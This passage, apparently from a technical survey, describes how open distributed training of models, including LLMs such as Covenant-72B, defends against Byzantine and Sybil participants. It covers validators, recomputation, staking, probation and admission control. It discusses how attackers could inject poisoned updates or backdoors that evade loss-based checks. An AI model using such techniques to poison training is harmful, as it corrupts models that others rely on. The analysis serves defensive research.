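| Basis for influence | What is scarce | How an attacker can still gain influence |
|---|---|---|
| Known membership | Recognised people or organisations | Take over a member or deceive whoever approves members |
| Staked money | Capital | Buy or borrow more of it |
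| Completed work | Computing power | Own or rent more hardware |
| Reputation | Time spent following the protocol | Behave well first and attack later |

A list of known members works for a small group, such as a few hospitals, but someone has to maintain it. An open network can instead require each participant to put down a stake, a deposit that the participant can lose by cheating. If votes are weighted by stake, an attacker gains nothing by dividing money among many names. When ten honest peers each stake 100 coins, an attacker needs 500 coins to reach one third of the total, whether under one name or 500. Because the one-third threshold applies to money, an honest majority of people does not protect the network from a rich attacker.

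Basing influence on completed work similarly ties the threshold to hardware. Reputation helps only if it takes effort to earn, since otherwise an attacker could earn it for all their identities at once. Stakes, work and reputation also require a way to identify who has cheated.

### Recomputing other peers' work

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combine robust aggregation with random checks. Their method is for groups that pool their computers to train one model on public data. Everyone has the data, so any peer can repeat another's calculation. A training step works as follows:

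1. Each peer computes a gradient on examples that a public random number determines. It splits the gradient into n parts, one for each of the n peers.
2. It broadcasts a hash of every part, which commits it to those values. It then sends the first part to the first peer, the second part to the second peer, and so on.
3. Each peer checks the parts it receives against the hashes and combines them by centred clipping. It broadcasts a hash of the result, then sends everyone the result itself.
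4. The peers jointly draw a random number that nobody can predict or control, and use it to choose m validators and a target for each.
5. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing its own next one. If the hashes differ, it accuses the target.

Each peer aggregates one part of the gradient, so it sends about two full gradients' worth of data per step instead of sending a full gradient to every other peer. The hashes and checks add data that grows with the square of the number of peers but not with the size of the model. Peers sign their broadcasts and ban anyone who sends conflicting versions to different peers.

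An aggregator could also return a false result for the part it aggregates. Centred clipping makes this easy to test, because the clipped differences between the inputs and the correct result add up to zero. Suppose the inputs are again 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and the rule clips differences at 1. The correct result is 1.25, which gives clipped differences of −0.35, −0.25, −0.25, −0.15 and 1. If the aggregator claims the result is 2, the clipped differences add up to −2.9.

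For this test, each peer publishes one number per part, because collecting whole vectors would take too much data. The number measures the peer's clipped difference along a random direction. The peers draw this direction only after the aggregator has committed to its result, so the aggregator can't choose an error that the test would miss. Accomplices could publish false numbers to hide an error, but validators recompute these numbers too.

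When a validator accuses a peer, all the others repeat that peer's calculation. They ban the accused if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false. Some violations leave no proof, such as failing to send data to one particular peer. In that case, a peer can have another removed only by leaving as well. Honest peers never use this against each other, so each use removes at least one Byzantine peer and at most one honest peer. If seven of 16 peers are Byzantine, removing one of each leaves six of 14, which lowers the Byzantine share from 43.8% to 42.9%.

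### What expulsion adds to filtering

A filter leaves attackers in place, so they can repeat a small bias in every step. With random checks, each attacker can cheat only a limited number of times on average before the others ban it. This improves the guarantee. To bring the length of the gradient down to ε, training needs a number of steps that includes two terms, apart from constants:

σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²)

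The first term comes from gradient noise and is the same without attackers. The second comes from the attacks, where δ is the initial Byzantine share and m is the number of validators. As ε shrinks, the first term grows faster, so attackers hardly slow down a long training run. For centred clipping with momentum on a trusted server, the attacks add a term of order δσ²/ε⁴, which never becomes negligible.

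The guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the peers are Byzantine, every peer can reach every other, and the list of peers can only shrink. The theorems for strongly convex losses with heavy-tailed noise, where extreme gradients are common, also require that attackers make up at most 15% of the peers that are not validating. With 16 peers and one validator, that means at most two attackers.

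The data must also be available to everyone, which excludes hospitals that want to keep patient records private. When all participants use the same data, there is no heterogeneity and so none of the permanent error it causes.

The 2021 experiments far exceeded the 15% limit on attackers. Sixteen peers trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10. Seven of them followed the protocol for 1,000 steps, then attacked in every step until the others banned them. With one validator, an honest peer checks a given attacker in about 4% of steps. At that rate, banning all seven should take about 40 steps on average. In the tests, it usually took fewer than 150.

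With strong clipping and one validator, accuracy recovered after every attack except *A Little Is Enough*. Recovery from that attack required two validators, or one eighth of the computing power. Centred clipping and median rules on a trusted server, which filtered updates without banning anyone, failed against most of the attacks. Without attackers, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6%.

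In another test, 16 machines trained the language model ALBERT-large, again with seven attackers. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been retrained to the same point from scratch. Gorbunov and colleagues left out the *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation attacks here because attackers would need an extra exchange in every step to compute the honest participants' average, which is hard to do efficiently on real networks.

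### Newcomers on probation

A fixed list of peers prevents Sybil attacks but excludes volunteers who want to join later. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore propose a probation period. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes their hashes, but the other peers don't use its gradients to update the model. It becomes a full member once randomly chosen validators have approved T of its gradients. One missing or false hash leads to a ban, even after probation. The number of newcomers on probation can be at most half the number of full members, and the rest wait in a queue.

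This ties the number of trusted identities to computing power. Suppose an attacker with one machine supports two identities by doing the work for a randomly chosen one in each step and inventing a hash for the other. Each identity passes a check half the time. If T is 10, the chance that an identity passes all its checks is 1 in 1,024, so the attacker gains about 0.002 trusted identities on average, compared with one from using the machine honestly for a single identity.

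The argument assumes that nobody can reuse another peer's gradient or find a way to compute it with less work. Attackers can also save some effort by approving one another without checking, so the argument holds only if they have slightly less than half of the computing power.

Probation also makes expulsion less effective, because a banned attacker can return under a new name. With 16 peers, seven of them malicious, and one validator, ten approvals by honest validators take about 280 steps on average. The attacker must work honestly during that time but can then attack again, and can repeat this indefinitely. The proof that attackers cheat only a limited number of times therefore no longer applies, and Gorbunov and colleagues describe probation as a heuristic.

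### What a ledger can secure

Open networks can also assign the checks to a small committee. If members are drawn at random from all identities, an attacker who registers 200 identities alongside 100 honest ones will hold two thirds of the seats on average. Blockchains often base influence on stake instead of the number of identities.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, use staked validators in a system called Gauntlet, which pays people to help train large language models (LLMs). It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain with its own digital currency. In each round, participants train on public text and upload their updates to their own cloud storage. They post the keys for reading this storage on the blockchain, which also serves as a common clock. Validators then assess the updates:

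- They check whether an update arrived on time and in the right format. They also compare a few of the participant's parameters with their own, to see whether its model is up to date.
- For a random selection of participants, they measure how much each update lowers the loss on random text. They turn the results into a rating, much as chess players gain or lose points after each game.
- They repeat the loss test on text assigned to that participant. An honest update usually helps more on text it was trained on, whereas a copied update does not.

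The validators combine these results into a score and post it on the blockchain, which pays participants accordingly. The training step scales the highest-scoring updates to equal length so that none dominates, then averages them.

Payments depend on the square of the score, which discourages people from splitting their hardware among several identities. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, a user with ten machines would earn 100 units with one strong identity but only 10 units by splitting them among ten weak ones. The rule does not deter an attacker who wants to damage the model and doesn't care about payment.

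The blockchain gives everyone the same record of storage keys, scores and deadlines, and makes that record hard to change. Validators judge whether an update is good by testing it, and the blockchain would record a wrong score just as reliably as a correct one. A low loss on ordinary text doesn't rule out a backdoor that affects only rare inputs. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a participant can send a harmful update before its score falls. They don't prove any limit on the damage.

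Gauntlet also depends on a few central parts. Cloud companies carry all the updates, and the validator with the largest stake supplies the list of updates to average and the saved models from which newcomers start. Participants could ignore the list, but their models would drift from the validator's and they would lose income. An earlier version let participants' models differ, as gossip does, but validators then struggled to tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between models.

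In its first live run, Gauntlet trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register, and each round averaged the 15 best updates. The model answered 51.0% of questions correctly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Lidin and colleagues report that equal scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants, but they do not say how many there were.

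### Open training of large language models

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only approved participants could help train two large models, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research's Psyche network. In 2026, two projects, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, opened training to outsiders. Covenant-72B uses Gauntlet, and Pluralis-8B uses Agora, a system designed for home computers (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Both projects describe participation as "permissionless", but the term means something different in each.

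| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Who may join | Anyone who registers on Bittensor | Anyone the operator's admission service accepts |
| Hardware expected | Eight B200 data-centre processors | One graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory |
| Outside contributors at a time | 16.9 on average, at most 20 | About 61 |
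| Who checks contributors | A validator tests updates in each round | The operator checks computers and software on entry, then monitors them |
| Central parts | Validator, cloud storage | Admission service, averaging, first and last parts of the model |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023, scored 65.6% and 84.3% respectively. Open participation can therefore produce a large working model, although the comparison is with a model several generations old.

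On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. The others failed a check, scored too low or looked like copies, but Lidin and colleagues do not say how many fell into each group. They count 70 participants over the whole run and call this a lower limit because identities on Bittensor can change hands. The count could also be too high, since one person can own several identities.

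Disputes over control can affect a network even when its validators work as intended. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. The company alleged that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and co-author of the first Gauntlet paper, still controlled the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant AI also accused Steeves of suspending its payments. He denied having the power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Bittensor's currency lost 15% of its value after the announcement, and a lower price makes it cheaper for an attacker to buy a large stake.

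Agora relies on admission control instead of stakes. A single service called the Authorizer checks each computer's hardware and connection, verifies that its software is unmodified, and assigns it a part of the model. It then issues a short-lived signed credential. Computers can check one another's credentials without contacting the Authorizer, and the operator can exclude a computer by refusing to renew its credential.

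Over 40 days, the Authorizer received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses. It rejected 99.98% of them, mostly because the limit of 60 outside contributors had been reached, and admitted 208 of the addresses at least once. Less than 0.5% of rejections had causes such as outdated or modified software. The limit makes false identities harder to use, but an attacker with several suitable computers and internet addresses could still apply for several places.

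Agora splits the model into seven stages, and each example passes through one computer in every stage. Outsiders work only on the five middle stages, alongside some of the operator's computers. The operator's computers also take a weighted mean of the parameters within each stage, so a contributor who got past the software check could in principle shift that mean by any amount.

Passing examples from stage to stage also lets a few malicious computers affect many examples. A typical middle stage had about 15 computers. If all the computers were equally fast and one in each of the five middle stages were malicious, the attackers would make up less than 7% of these computers but handle 29% of the examples at some point. Their false results would affect the gradients that honest computers calculate in other stages.

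Other projects check smaller pieces of work. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), outside computers produce worked answers, and a separate group of machines uses them to train the model by reinforcement learning. Validators check that the answers came from the current model using TOPLOC, a kind of fingerprint that tolerates rounding differences between processors but reveals tampering. Checking an answer is much faster than producing it, but TOPLOC does not check the training machines' updates.

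*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor system that divides a model among participants. Validators continually measure each participant's contribution, and participants are paid in proportion to the work they do. Proportional payments give them no reason to combine hardware under one identity, unlike Gauntlet's squared scores, but require accurate measurement. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) lists real-time measurement that withstands Byzantine participants as a problem for future research.

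The robustness theorems for servers and peers do not cover the Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B runs. Covenant-72B adjusts updates by their median length before averaging them, which limits how far one update can move the model but not the direction. Nothing guarantees that most of the selected updates come from independent, honest people. Gorbunov and colleagues' theorems do not apply either, because they require exact recomputation and Gauntlet lets participants use additional data and choose their own training settings. Agora uses a mean, so its security depends on the Authorizer keeping attackers out.
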